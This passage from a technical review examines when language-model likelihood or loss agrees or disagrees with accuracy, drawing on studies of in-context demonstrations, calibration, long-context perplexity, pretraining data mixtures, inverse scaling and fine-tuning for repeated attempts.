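Kossen and colleagues then gave the demonstrations random labels. At the largest number of demonstrations, this usually reduced both likelihood and accuracy wherever the model could do the task in the first place. But a larger drop in likelihood did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. When the task was classifying sentences as subjective or objective, random labels lowered Llama 2 70B's average log-likelihood by 0.53 and its accuracy by 29.8 percentage points. Llama 2 7B's average log-likelihood fell less, by 0.39, but its accuracy fell more, by 39.8 points. Random labels did not significantly improve one measure while significantly harming the other in any of the 90 combinations of model and task.

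Min and colleagues had earlier concluded that random labels barely hurt performance. Kossen and colleagues attribute their different result partly to that study's use of accuracy, which can hide large changes in probability, and partly to its use of only 16 demonstrations. Random labels hurt performance more as the number of demonstrations grew.

The small Falcon models were exceptions. On film reviews, the likelihood they gave the correct label improved even as the prompt included more randomly labelled demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations helped these models recognise a familiar task, although the models could not have learned the task from random labels.

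In another experiment, the researchers swapped the labels, so that good reviews were labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive". The models followed the swapped labels more often than chance, but they were less certain than with normal labels. At the largest number of demonstrations, swapping the labels raised entropy on film reviews by 0.48 for Llama 2 13B and by 0.17 for Llama 2 70B. Instructions explaining the swap helped at first but made no lasting difference.

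Experiments with swapped labels show why likelihood and accuracy must refer to the same answer. As a model learns the swap, it assigns more probability to the demonstrations' incorrect labels, and its accuracy at judging the reviews' real sentiment falls below one half. The probability of the true labels also falls, so likelihood and accuracy agree when both are measured against the true labels. A later section covers a subtler version of this problem, in which otherwise correct demonstrations contain misleading cues.

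### When more demonstrations reduce accuracy

Accuracy sometimes falls even when every added demonstration is correct. Three studies provide examples:

- Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning*, varied the number of demonstrations for each class of answer.
- Yang, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Demonstration Examples are Equally Beneficial*, compared 8 demonstrations with 16.
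- Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners*, compared the most demonstrations that their hardware allowed with a number chosen on separate validation questions.

The table gives total numbers of demonstrations. In SST-5, the model predicts a film review's rating on a five-step scale. In CB, it decides whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

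| Study | Model | Task | Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4 | CB | 3 → 48 | 89.3% → 82.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4 | SST-5 | 5 → 160 | 45.3% → 43.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | OPT-13B | CB | 3 → 12 | 73.2% → 58.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | SST-5 | 5 → 20 | 43.6% → 38.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-style, 6.7B | Customer reviews | 8 → 16 | 73.0% → 60.9% |
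| Yang and colleagues | GPT-style, 355M | Film reviews | 8 → 16 | 72.1% → 64.4% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | validated number → 80 | 71.2% → 66.6% |

Adding demonstrations did not always lower accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy on customer reviews rose from 83.7% with the fewest demonstrations to 95.9% with the most. Its accuracy on CB fell by several times the standard deviation between random draws of demonstrations, but its fall on SST-5 was well within that variation. For OPT-13B and Cerebras-GPT, Zhao and colleagues chose the best number of demonstrations using the same questions on which they reported accuracy, which exaggerates the advantage of that number. They did not report likelihood.

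Yang and colleagues averaged their results over 100 random sets of demonstrations, so an unlucky draw probably did not cause the falls in accuracy they found. The drop on customer reviews was unusual, however. Across all eight tasks, the 6.7B model's average accuracy hardly changed, from 68.1% with 8 demonstrations to 67.5% with 16.

Yang and colleagues also measured the likelihood of the demonstrations' labels. They hid each label in turn, had the model predict it from the rest of the prompt, and averaged the log-probabilities of the correct labels. They used this score to decide how much weight the model's attention should give each demonstration. Across different weightings on one set of film reviews, the score had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Choosing weights that improved the score raised the 6.7B model's accuracy on customer reviews from 60.9% to 81.9% with 16 demonstrations,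 almost the same as the 82.0% it reached with 8. Higher likelihood went with higher accuracy when they compared weightings, but they did not compare the score between numbers of demonstrations.

Yuan and colleagues also saw accuracy fall in a stronger model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, its accuracy declined with more demonstrations in five of seven subject areas. For their smaller open models, they calculated the perplexity of each demonstration's answer given the demonstrations before it. This gives the likelihood curve needed for comparison with accuracy, but they used it only to choose settings for their own method and did not report it alongside accuracy. They did not measure accuracy on the demonstrations in the same way, because the model would see the correct earlier tokens of each answer and so appear more accurate than it is.

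None of these experiments shows reference likelihood improving while accuracy falls as demonstrations are added. The studies that found falling accuracy did not report reference likelihood at each number of demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues did, and they describe no such disagreement. Running the missing test on open models would take little extra work. Zhao and colleagues' procedure already picks the most probable label, so anyone repeating it could also record the probability of the correct one. If that probability fell along with accuracy, extra demonstrations would be making the model worse at the task by both measures.

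### Why a longer prompt can hurt

Zhao and colleagues suggest that each demonstration gives the model information about the task but also makes the prompt longer and less like the model's training text. Accuracy rises or falls depending on which effect is stronger.

Yuan and colleagues propose a more specific cause, competition for attention. A transformer's attention weights add up to one, so any weight on the demonstrations is unavailable to the query. In each attention calculation,

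output = (1 − λ) × (result from the query) + λ × (result from the demonstrations)

where λ is the share of the weight that goes to the demonstrations. Suppose that the query has 50 tokens, each demonstration has 100, and every token receives equal weight. With one demonstration λ is 0.67, with ten it is 0.95, and with a hundred it is 0.995. Real models do not weight tokens equally, but Yuan and colleagues confirmed that the average attention to each query token fell as they added demonstrations.

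To separate the effect of length from that of content, Yuan and colleagues inserted blank spaces after each of 100 demonstrations. The spaces contained no information about the task, but attention to the query and accuracy both fell. This supports their explanation that diluted attention lowers accuracy, but it doesn't rule out Zhao and colleagues' alternative, since long runs of spaces are also unusual text. Diluted attention also can't be a complete explanation, because added demonstrations compete with the query for attention even on tasks where accuracy rises. Yuan and colleagues accept that demonstrations help at first, and they suggest that weaker models benefit from more of them before accuracy peaks.

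They then removed parts of the demonstrations in a task where LongChat 7B had to count the letter A in a short list. Hiding the 40% of tokens that received the least attention raised accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7%, whereas hiding a random 40% cut it to 35.0%. The score they call perplexity improved from 0.610 to 0.572 in the first case and worsened to 1.636 in the second. Perplexity cannot be below 1, so the score is probably an average NLL, and the paper does not specify whose answers it was computed on. In either case, likelihood and accuracy rose and fell together.

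Another way to lengthen a prompt without adding information is to repeat its text. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that Llama 7B classified new film reviews with 74.0% accuracy when given one labelled review. When they repeated that review's text to match the length of an eight-demonstration prompt, but included its label only once, accuracy fell to 60.7%. With eight different labelled reviews, accuracy was 95.4%.

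Language models are good at continuing repeated text, so the average loss over the repetitive prompt was probably very low. If so, the likelihood of the prompt improved while accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this loss, and how well a model predicts the fifth copy of a review does not indicate how much probability it gives to the correct label for a new one.

### Calibration and the number of demonstrations

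Zhang and colleagues mainly studied how demonstrations affect calibration. They defined confidence as the probability of the model's chosen answer, so their confidence scores are own-output likelihoods. As they added the first few demonstrations, accuracy usually improved, but expected calibration error (ECE) often rose. On some tasks, ECE fell again with further demonstrations.

The results for Llama 30B show how much the pattern depends on the task. Commonsense QA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and AG News involves identifying the topic of a news story.

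| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense QA, accuracy | 0.356 | 0.589 | 0.608 | 0.644 | 0.653 |
| Commonsense QA, ECE | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.290 | 0.283 | 0.289 |
| AG News, accuracy | 0.370 | 0.830 | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.855 |
| AG News, ECE | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

On Commonsense QA, the model became more accurate but much less well calibrated. The demonstrations for this task included written reasoning, which may have contributed to the worse calibration, since Zhang and colleagues found that calibration deteriorated when models wrote explanations before answering. On AG News, a single demonstration improved both accuracy and calibration. Some of the paper's tables give conflicting ECE values for the same setting on other tasks, but they agree on the values shown here.

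The first demonstration on AG News seems to have taught the model to answer with one of the four permitted topics. With no demonstrations, the average entropy of the answer token was 3.92. If all the probability had been on those topics, entropy could not have exceeded 1.39 in nats, or 2 in bits, so much of it must have been on other words. One demonstration reduced entropy to 0.65 and raised average confidence from 0.214 to 0.821. Kossen and colleagues excluded this kind of improvement by rescaling the label probabilities.

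We can't infer from a rise in ECE how reference likelihood changed, because higher accuracy tends to improve it and worse calibration tends to reduce it. Zhang and colleagues did not report the net effect.

Temperature scaling improved calibration only slightly in these experiments. For Llama 2 7B on film reviews with one demonstration, it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.223 to 0.197. A more flexible method, which fits a correction and then averages the corrected scores within bins, reduced ECE to 0.007. Temperature scaling may therefore not be enough to recalibrate a model before comparing its loss at different numbers of demonstrations.

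### Why perplexity can miss a forgotten fact

Researchers also lengthen prompts by giving models whole documents, and often judge the results by perplexity. The likelihood in this case is that of general text. It is convenient because it requires no questions or reference answers. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) describes the usual sliding-window method, in which the model predicts each token from at most the K tokens before it:

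NLL of token i = −log P(token i | the previous K tokens)

The evaluator averages this over the document, but most words are easy to predict from the sentence or paragraph around them, and only a few depend on something many pages earlier.

Suppose a document has 100,000 tokens and an average loss of 2.0 nats per token. Near the end, five tokens restate an access code that appeared on the first page. A model that can retrieve the code has a loss of 0.1 on each of these tokens, and a model that cannot has a loss of 6. The failure adds 29.5 nats to the total loss but only 0.0003 to the average, so perplexity rises from 7.389 to 7.391. If the second model's loss on the other tokens is even 0.001 nats lower on average, it has the lower perplexity, although it cannot answer a question about the code.

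*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared three long-context models on perplexity and on tasks such as question answering and summarisation, and found that perplexity was inconsistent with performance on most of the tasks. Llama 2, which can read only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity similar to that of the long-context models. The paper concludes that perplexity mainly reflects how well a model uses nearby text. This would also explain why ALiBi, a way of handling word positions that makes a model give more weight to nearby words, keeps perplexity low on texts longer than those in training.

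Fang and colleagues (2025) developed a measure called LongPPL to address the mismatch. Veličković and colleagues quote them as offering two possible explanations for it, that log-likelihood is itself a flawed measure or that it is averaged over unrepresentative tokens, and favouring the second. LongPPL therefore gives more weight to tokens that depend on distant text, which it finds by comparing a model's predictions with a long context and with a short one. If the probability of a digit in the access code rises from 0.01 with only the last few paragraphs to 0.8 with the whole document, that digit should count much more than a word such as "the", with a probability of 0.6 either way. The comparison must use a model that can draw on the distant text, because a model that had forgotten the code would make its digits look unimportant.

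Veličković and colleagues argue that both explanations are correct. Their proof about copied strings supports the averaging explanation, and their analysis of confidence points to a flaw in the measure that reweighting the tokens would not fix.

LongPPL did worse than ordinary perplexity in a test on much shorter texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used Gemma 3 4B to compare measures for judging different styles of written reasoning. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of LongPPL, with short contexts of 64 and 256 tokens, had 0.60 and 0.62. The paper suggests that the reasoning was too short for a long-context correction to help, so the result is not evidence against using LongPPL on the long documents for which Fang and colleagues designed it.

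## Experiments that vary pretraining data and model size

Experiments that vary the pretraining data have come closer than prompt experiments to showing correct answers becoming more probable while performance falls. In one set of experiments, translation models assigned higher probability to reference translations while the translations they generated got worse. More often, lower loss goes with better results, but this depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss and on how else the models differ.

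### Translation models with lower loss and worse translations

Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pretrained T5 models with 3 billion parameters on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, alone or mixed, without repeating any text. They saved copies at intervals and fine-tuned each one to translate from English into one of the other languages. On the same translation task, they measured cross-entropy loss, which reflects the likelihood the model assigns to held-out reference translations, and scored the translations the model generated.

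The main score was BLEU, which counts how many sequences of one to four words in the model's translation also appear in the reference. Isik and colleagues also used ROUGE, another measure of overlap, and COMET, which uses a trained model to rate the translation. None of these is strictly a measure of accuracy, because a sentence can have many good translations.

To describe how well the pretraining text suits a translation task, the researchers defined an alignment score:

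alignment = P(source) × P(target) + 0.7 × P(source) + 0.8 × P(target)

Here P(source) and P(target) are the shares of the pretraining text in the language the model translates from and the language it translates into. For English to French, an equal mixture of the two languages scores 1, French alone 0.8, English alone 0.7 and German alone 0. The paper acknowledges that other definitions are possible.

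Isik and colleagues fitted one law to the translation scores and another to the loss, where D is the number of pretraining tokens:

score = (log(A × D^α))^β

loss = E + B / D^γ

The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each combination of pretraining and fine-tuning data. In one English-to-German setting, the fitted constants give a BLEU score of about 12 after 10 billion pretraining tokens and 18 after 100 billion. Under these laws, more pretraining always raises the score and lowers the loss, so neither law can describe results that get worse with more pretraining.

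The loss followed its law in every setting, but BLEU did not:

| Translation task | Pretraining text | Alignment | Loss as pretraining grows | BLEU as pretraining grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | Half English, half French | 1 | Falls | Rises |
| English to French | French only | 0.8 | Falls | Rises |
| English to French | English only | 0.7 | Falls | Rises, then fluctuates or falls |
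| English to French | German only or Romanian only | 0 | Falls | Rises, then fluctuates or falls |
| English to German | English only | 0.7 | Falls | Rises |
| English to German | French only or Romanian only | 0 | Falls | Rises |

With English-only pretraining, the French scores broke down when the fine-tuning set had 42 million or 210 million tokens. With the full 21 billion tokens, the scores hardly depended on pretraining. COMET scores followed the same pattern as BLEU scores. The French scores of a smaller T5 model, with 770 million parameters, also broke down after English-only pretraining.

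Poor alignment and a small fine-tuning set were therefore not enough to cause the problem. English-to-German scores kept rising even when the pretraining text contained neither language, and English-to-Romanian scores rose after English-only pretraining. Isik and colleagues observe that the breakdowns occurred with the pretraining data that gave the lowest scores overall, but they do not identify the cause. They rule out overly short translations, because BLEU's penalty for these never applied, so the models must have produced fewer matching phrases. COMET scores also fell, which makes it unlikely that the drop in BLEU came only from good translations with unusual wording.

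The difference between the two measurements might explain the result. The loss measures how well the model predicts each word from the reference's earlier words, but when the model translates, it must continue from its own earlier words, including any mistakes. It could therefore get better at predicting the reference without translating better, especially if most of the improvement came from routine words. Comparing the loss on routine words with the loss on words that determine whether the translation is correct would test this.

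### Larger models that did worse

Earlier research had found tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, although the larger models predicted general text better. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, collected such tasks through a public contest. They received 99 submissions, tested them on several families of models trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 operations, and awarded prizes to 11. Human workers agreed with at least 98% of the answers they checked in each winning task, so faulty answer keys do not explain the results.

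McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Example | Correct answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | Write a quote ending in "heavy" that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" | heavy | fonder |
| The model imitates common errors | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Yes | No |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Is a beagle *not* a type of dog, or *not* a type of pigeon? | pigeon | dog |
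| Correct demonstrations mislead | Judge whether a bet was worth taking, after examples in which every good bet won | Depends on the odds | Depends on who won |

In these experiments, the likelihood of general text improved, but the likelihood of the correct answers often got worse. If a small model gets a two-option question right and a large one gets it wrong, the large model must give the correct option a smaller share of the probability. In Prompt Injection, the one winning task scored by loss instead of accuracy, the loss on the correct output fell until models reached about 10^21 operations and then rose. Inverse scaling therefore means that models improve on general text while getting worse on a particular task, whereas Isik and colleagues found that measures of the same task disagreed.

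Many of the trends reversed in still larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance kept getting worse with size on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one. They suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier "distractor", medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore it. They did not test this explanation directly.

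Adding a single demonstration to the prompt also turned the four remaining declines into recoveries or flat trends. When the demonstration included written reasoning, PaLM models of every size were almost always right on Modus Tollens, the task with the question about John's pet.

GPT-4, released in 2023, also did almost perfectly on Modus Tollens, but on altered quotations it scored below chance and worse than every GPT-3 model. Modus Tollens is a weak test of logic because the correct answer is always "Yes". McKenzie and colleagues note that a general preference for "Yes" or "No" could explain why most models scored close to either 100% or 0%. Even when accuracy recovered, the largest PaLM model often did no better than the smallest, so a recovery did not mean that a task was solved. All these models are several generations old, so the results are evidence about how scaling can work rather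 than about what current models get wrong. Accuracy also fell below chance in a similar way within single training runs of the Pythia models, which a later section describes.

### Rising loss with rising accuracy

The opposite disagreement occurs when developers run short of new text and train on the same text repeatedly. After enough passes through the data, called epochs, a model begins to memorise its training text, and its loss on unseen text rises. Developers usually take this as a sign to stop training.

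Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary next-token model with 1 billion parameters for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its loss on unseen general text fell and then rose, but its accuracy on multiple-choice tests kept improving throughout. Their paper, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, mainly concerns diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in any order.

Ni and colleagues measured the NLL of the right option and the average NLL of the wrong ones throughout training. Both rose as the model overfitted, so the reference likelihood got worse along with the likelihood of general text. But the NLL of the wrong options rose faster. In an invented example, the right option's NLL rises from 10 to 12 and the only wrong option's rises from 11 to 15. The right option becomes about one-seventh as probable, but its share of the two options' combined probability rises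 from 73% to 95%.

The average gap could widen solely because of questions that the model already gets right, but here accuracy rose too. Ni and colleagues suggest that repetition makes the model overconfident about some passages, and that its confident mistakes raise the loss. Fine-tuning on answers can produce similar overconfidence, as the next section explains.

The same explanation may apply to written answers. Ni and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code. The next-token model's validation loss began to rise early, but its performance on programming tests usually declined only later. They suggest that confident mistakes on unimportant tokens do little harm to a program, but they did not measure the important tokens separately. Enough repetition eventually reduced benchmark performance too.

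### When a lower loss predicts better results

Several later studies of repeated data found that lower loss went with higher accuracy. They mostly compared models near their lowest loss, whereas Ni and colleagues followed a single model well past that point. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) chose training methods by validation loss alone and ran three multiple-choice tests only afterward. The improvements in loss carried over to the tests, and this agreement could not have come from choosing methods that did well on them.

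In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to delay overfitting by altering the training text, such as by replacing some words at random or reversing their order. They trained small models on 75 million tokens and tested each at the checkpoint with its lowest loss. All seven models trained on altered text had a lower loss than the ordinary model and a higher average accuracy on five benchmarks. But the model with the lowest loss was not the most accurate, and across all eight models the reported figures give a rank correlation of about 0.6 between lower loss and higher accuracy. The accuracies ranged from 41.0% to 43.3%, and guessing would score about 40%, so noise could easily change the order.

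Noise is a more general problem. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between saved copies of a model, particularly a small one. Averages over tasks were steadier, and where the results formed a clear curve, the best batch size (the amount of text used for each training update) was nearly the same as the one that gave the lowest validation loss. When loss improves but the score on one benchmark falls, the fall may therefore be due to chance in which copy the researchers tested.

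Larger experiments have found that likelihood and accuracy are closely related when the training data stay the same. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a fixed mixture of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted S-shaped curves that predicted benchmark accuracy from measures such as evaluation loss and the log-probability of the correct answer. The curves explained more than 95% of the variation in accuracy.

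Despite the close fit, Krajewski and colleagues predicted the accuracy of larger models from smaller ones better when they did not use loss as an intermediate step. Predicting accuracy directly from the amount of training computation gave an average error of 1.5 percentage points. Predicting the NLL first and then converting it into accuracy gave an average error of 4.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the formula. They attribute the difference to errors in the predicted NLL, which grow when it is converted into accuracy.

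Even with the same training text, other training choices can weaken the link between lower loss and higher accuracy. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to do better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups tested, some lower-loss models did worse. The study compares loss before fine-tuning with accuracy after it, so those lower-loss models may have adapted less well to the new task.

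Comparing models from different families is harder still. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested six Qwen models and three Llama models on four business tasks. On the same 200 examples per task, they measured each model's loss on the reference response and had GPT-5.5 grade the model's own response. Within each family, models with lower loss scored higher on every task. Across the two families combined, the rank correlation between loss and score was only −0.35 (it would be −1 if lower loss always meant a higher score). On agentic tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but scored lower.

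Part of that difference could come from how the families divide text into tokens. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer predictions for the same passage, so its average loss per prediction is not directly comparable with that of a model that uses shorter ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring bits per byte, which is the total NLL in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text.

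O'Neill and colleagues also fine-tuned one model from each family while varying only the learning rate and batch size. With the model, task and fine-tuning method fixed, the correlations between loss and score ranged from −0.38 to −0.88. Loss was probably a better guide to score here than it would otherwise have been, because the developers had refined every training example until it passed the evaluation they later used for grading. Imitating these examples more closely therefore meant imitating responses known to score well.

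### Choosing the validation text

When the training mixture changes, whether lower loss goes with higher accuracy can depend on the validation text. Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, trained models with 510 million parameters on different mixtures of seven sources. They measured loss on held-out text from each source and on questions with correct answers from four benchmarks. They also measured average accuracy on ten other tasks, such as trivia and everyday reasoning. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with lower loss tended to be more accurate.

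| Text used to measure loss | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers from other benchmarks | 0.84 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 0.77 |
| CommonCrawl (web pages) | 0.74 |
| Books | 0.57 |
| Wikipedia | 0.05 |
| StackExchange (technical questions and answers) | −0.09 |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | −0.23 |
| GitHub (computer code) | −0.34 |
| Average of the seven training sources | 0.28 |

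The correlations are probably negative because the sources compete for a fixed amount of training. A mixture with more code lowers the loss on code but contains less of the ordinary prose that these tasks resemble. The tasks included no programming. If they had, loss on GitHub might well have predicted accuracy.

Belenki and colleagues then used small models to predict which mixtures would minimise different losses, and trained models with 1 billion parameters on those mixtures. The table compares these models with models trained on two simpler mixtures.

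| How they chose the mixture | Perplexity on training sources | Perplexity on benchmark text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise loss on training sources | 8.04 | 22.89 | 35.2% |
| Use all sources equally | 8.08 | 22.86 | 35.9% |
| Use sources in proportion to their size | 8.45 | 20.81 | 37.0% |
| Minimise both losses together | 9.26 | 20.59 | 38.3% |
| Minimise loss on benchmark text | 10.44 | 19.96 | 38.2% |

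Of the five models, the one that best predicted general text from the training sources was the least accurate. With three more models trained on mixtures from earlier methods, the reported figures give a rank correlation of −0.74 between accuracy and better prediction of the training sources, and 0.90 between accuracy and better prediction of benchmark text. These correlations are rough because there are only eight models and their accuracies span about three percentage points, but the models' ranking clearly differs between the two kinds of text.

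Loss on a task's own text does not always correlate strongly with accuracy on that task. The correlation was 0.90 for the easier set of ARC science questions but only 0.25 for MultiRC, a reading test. Belenki and colleagues computed the loss over the whole prompt as well as the answer. MultiRC prompts contain long passages, so most of the loss on MultiRC probably reflects how well the model predicts the passage rather than whether it can answer the question.

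*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) avoided this by measuring bits per byte on only the correct response for tasks that were too hard for its models, such as mathematics and programming. Across model sizes and several ways of stretching limited data, these values fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss. This curve relates one likelihood to another, so it does not show that the models solved more problems. The paper also found a single curve for average accuracy on five easier benchmarks, which is more direct evidence that validation loss predicted performance on them.

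## Experiments that fine-tune on answers or reward confidence

Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers raises reference likelihood, the probability the model assigns to those answers. In some kinds of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and developers reward it for confidence or consistency. This raises own-output likelihood, the probability the model assigns to what it writes, whether or not the answers are right. Long fine-tuning on correct answers can lower accuracy when the model gets many attempts at each problem, while rewarding confidence for too long can severely lower accuracy even when it gets only one.

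### Longer fine-tuning and repeated attempts

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12,000 problems from MATH and tested it on 500 others. The model learned to give the final answer without written reasoning. They measured pass@N after each epoch.

| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
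| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Single attempts kept improving while large numbers of attempts became less useful. Llama 3 70B followed nearly the same pattern, with its pass@1 rising from 5.9% to 7.9% and its pass@4,000 falling from 84.2% to 65.9%.

The pass@4,000 scores partly measure how varied the model's guesses are. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the 8B model's score fell from 80.5% to 35.8%. But AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 4,000 random guesses would include the right one about 98% of the time. The decline matters most for tasks such as programming or formal proof, where a checker can pick out a correct attempt.

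Chen and colleagues do not report cross-entropy loss on the training or test problems. The loss on the training answers almost certainly fell, because training minimises it. The test loss may well have risen. A fall in pass@4,000 means that on more problems the model gives the correct answer a probability of roughly 1 in 4,000 or less, and an answer that unlikely has an NLL of at least 8.3. If the test loss did rise, the result resembles what Ni and colleagues found in repeated pretraining, where loss on unseen text and single-answer accuracy both rose.

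The team measured the probability the model gave its greedy answers on the test problems. This probability rose with each epoch, but by the end only a small fraction of the model's most confident answers were right.

### Why high confidence wastes attempts

On a single problem, raising the probability of the correct answer always raises pass@N. With two problems, a loss on one can outweigh a gain on the other. Chen and colleagues compare a model that is certain of its answers, but right on only one of the two problems, with a model that gives each correct answer a probability of 0.1. With one attempt per problem, the certain model solves 50% of the problems and the uncertain model solves 10% on average. With ten attempts, the certain model still solves 50%, because it repeats the same answer to each problem, while the uncertain model solves an average of 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

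The model that is certain has an infinite loss because it gives one correct answer zero probability. With less extreme numbers (also invented), the loss and pass@10 can both fall.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer, easy problem | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the correct answer, hard problem | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Average NLL of the correct answers | 2.30 | 2.01 |
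| Pass@1 | 10% | 46% |
| Pass@10, easy problem | 65% | almost 100% |
| Pass@10, hard problem | 65% | 18% |
| Pass@10, average | 65% | 59% |

Ten attempts already solved the easy problem 65% of the time, so its success rate could rise by at most 35 percentage points, while the hard problem's rate fell by 47. A small increase in p, the chance of success per attempt, raises pass@N by N(1 − p)^(N−1) times that increase. For ten attempts, this multiplier is 3.9 when p is 0.10 and about 10^(−8) when p is 0.90.

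Chen and colleagues also prove limits on how confident a model should be for a given number of attempts. Suppose a model has narrowed a problem down to two answers, one with a 75% chance of being right and the other with 25%. To have the best chance of being right at least once, it should give the likelier answer a probability of 1 if it has one attempt, 0.75 if it has two, and 0.53 if it has ten. With many attempts, it should try both answers almost equally often.

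### A loss that limits confidence

Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the usual loss on each training answer, −ln p, with one based on the chance of producing that answer at least once in N attempts:

loss = −ln(1 − (1 − p)^N)

With N = 1 this is the ordinary loss. For larger N, the new loss changes the model in the same direction as the ordinary one but multiplies each example's effect by

F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

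F is close to 1 when p is far below 1/N and drops towards zero once p is well above it. In the two-problem example with N = 10, F after training is 0.91 for the hard problem and less than one hundred-millionth for the easy one. Training therefore stops making the model more confident about answers it would almost certainly find anyway. Under the ordinary loss, easy problems caused much of the harm. By late in the first epoch, further training on the easiest problems was already making the model less likely to solve test problems within 256 attempts.

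Models trained with the new loss became much less overconfident, and each did best when the N in its loss was close to the number of attempts in the test. For example, a model trained for hundreds of attempts did worse than others when it had only a few.

The gains were smaller when the model learned from full written solutions. The probability of a final answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that leads to it. There are too many of these to compute, so the team estimated the probability from 64 samples when calculating the loss.

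| Epoch | Pass@1, ordinary loss | Pass@1, new loss | Pass@64, ordinary loss | Pass@64, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 5.0% | 51.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 8.3% | 61.7% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 7.8% | 60.9% | 64.3% |

With the ordinary loss, pass@64 hardly changed between the third and fifth epochs, a much smaller decline than when the model answered directly. The model's confidence in its most common answers also rose less, which supports the explanation that overconfidence causes the decline.

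In formal theorem proving, where software checks every step, the team applied the loss to each step with several values of N. The best of these models proved 56.5% of the theorems in one test with about 4,000 attempts, compared with 55.6% for ordinary training. Pooling the attempts of five models trained with different values, including the ordinary one, raised this to 62.2%, while the ordinary model alone reached 57.0% with the same total number of attempts. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining models that searched in different ways.

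### Rewards for certainty and agreement

Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it reference solutions to imitate. The model writes several responses to each problem, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training raises the probability of responses that score above average. In mathematics, the rule usually compares the final answer with the correct one. When the correct answers aren't available, researchers can calculate the reward from the model's own outputs.

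*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five such rewards. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the response, y_t is the token at position t, and π_t is the model's probability distribution at that position. U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | average over positions of KL(U, π_t) |
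| Token entropy | minus the average over positions of H(π_t) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) × sum of ln π_t(y_t) |
| Probability | product of π_t(y_t) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0 |

H is entropy, and KL measures how far the model's distribution is from uniform. With V tokens in the vocabulary,

H(π_t) = −sum over tokens v of π_t(v) ln π_t(v)

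KL(U, π_t) = −ln V − (1/V) × sum over tokens v of ln π_t(v)

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the self-certainty is 0.43. If it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy falls to 0.17 and the self-certainty rises to 2.08. Both rewards therefore favour the more confident prediction.

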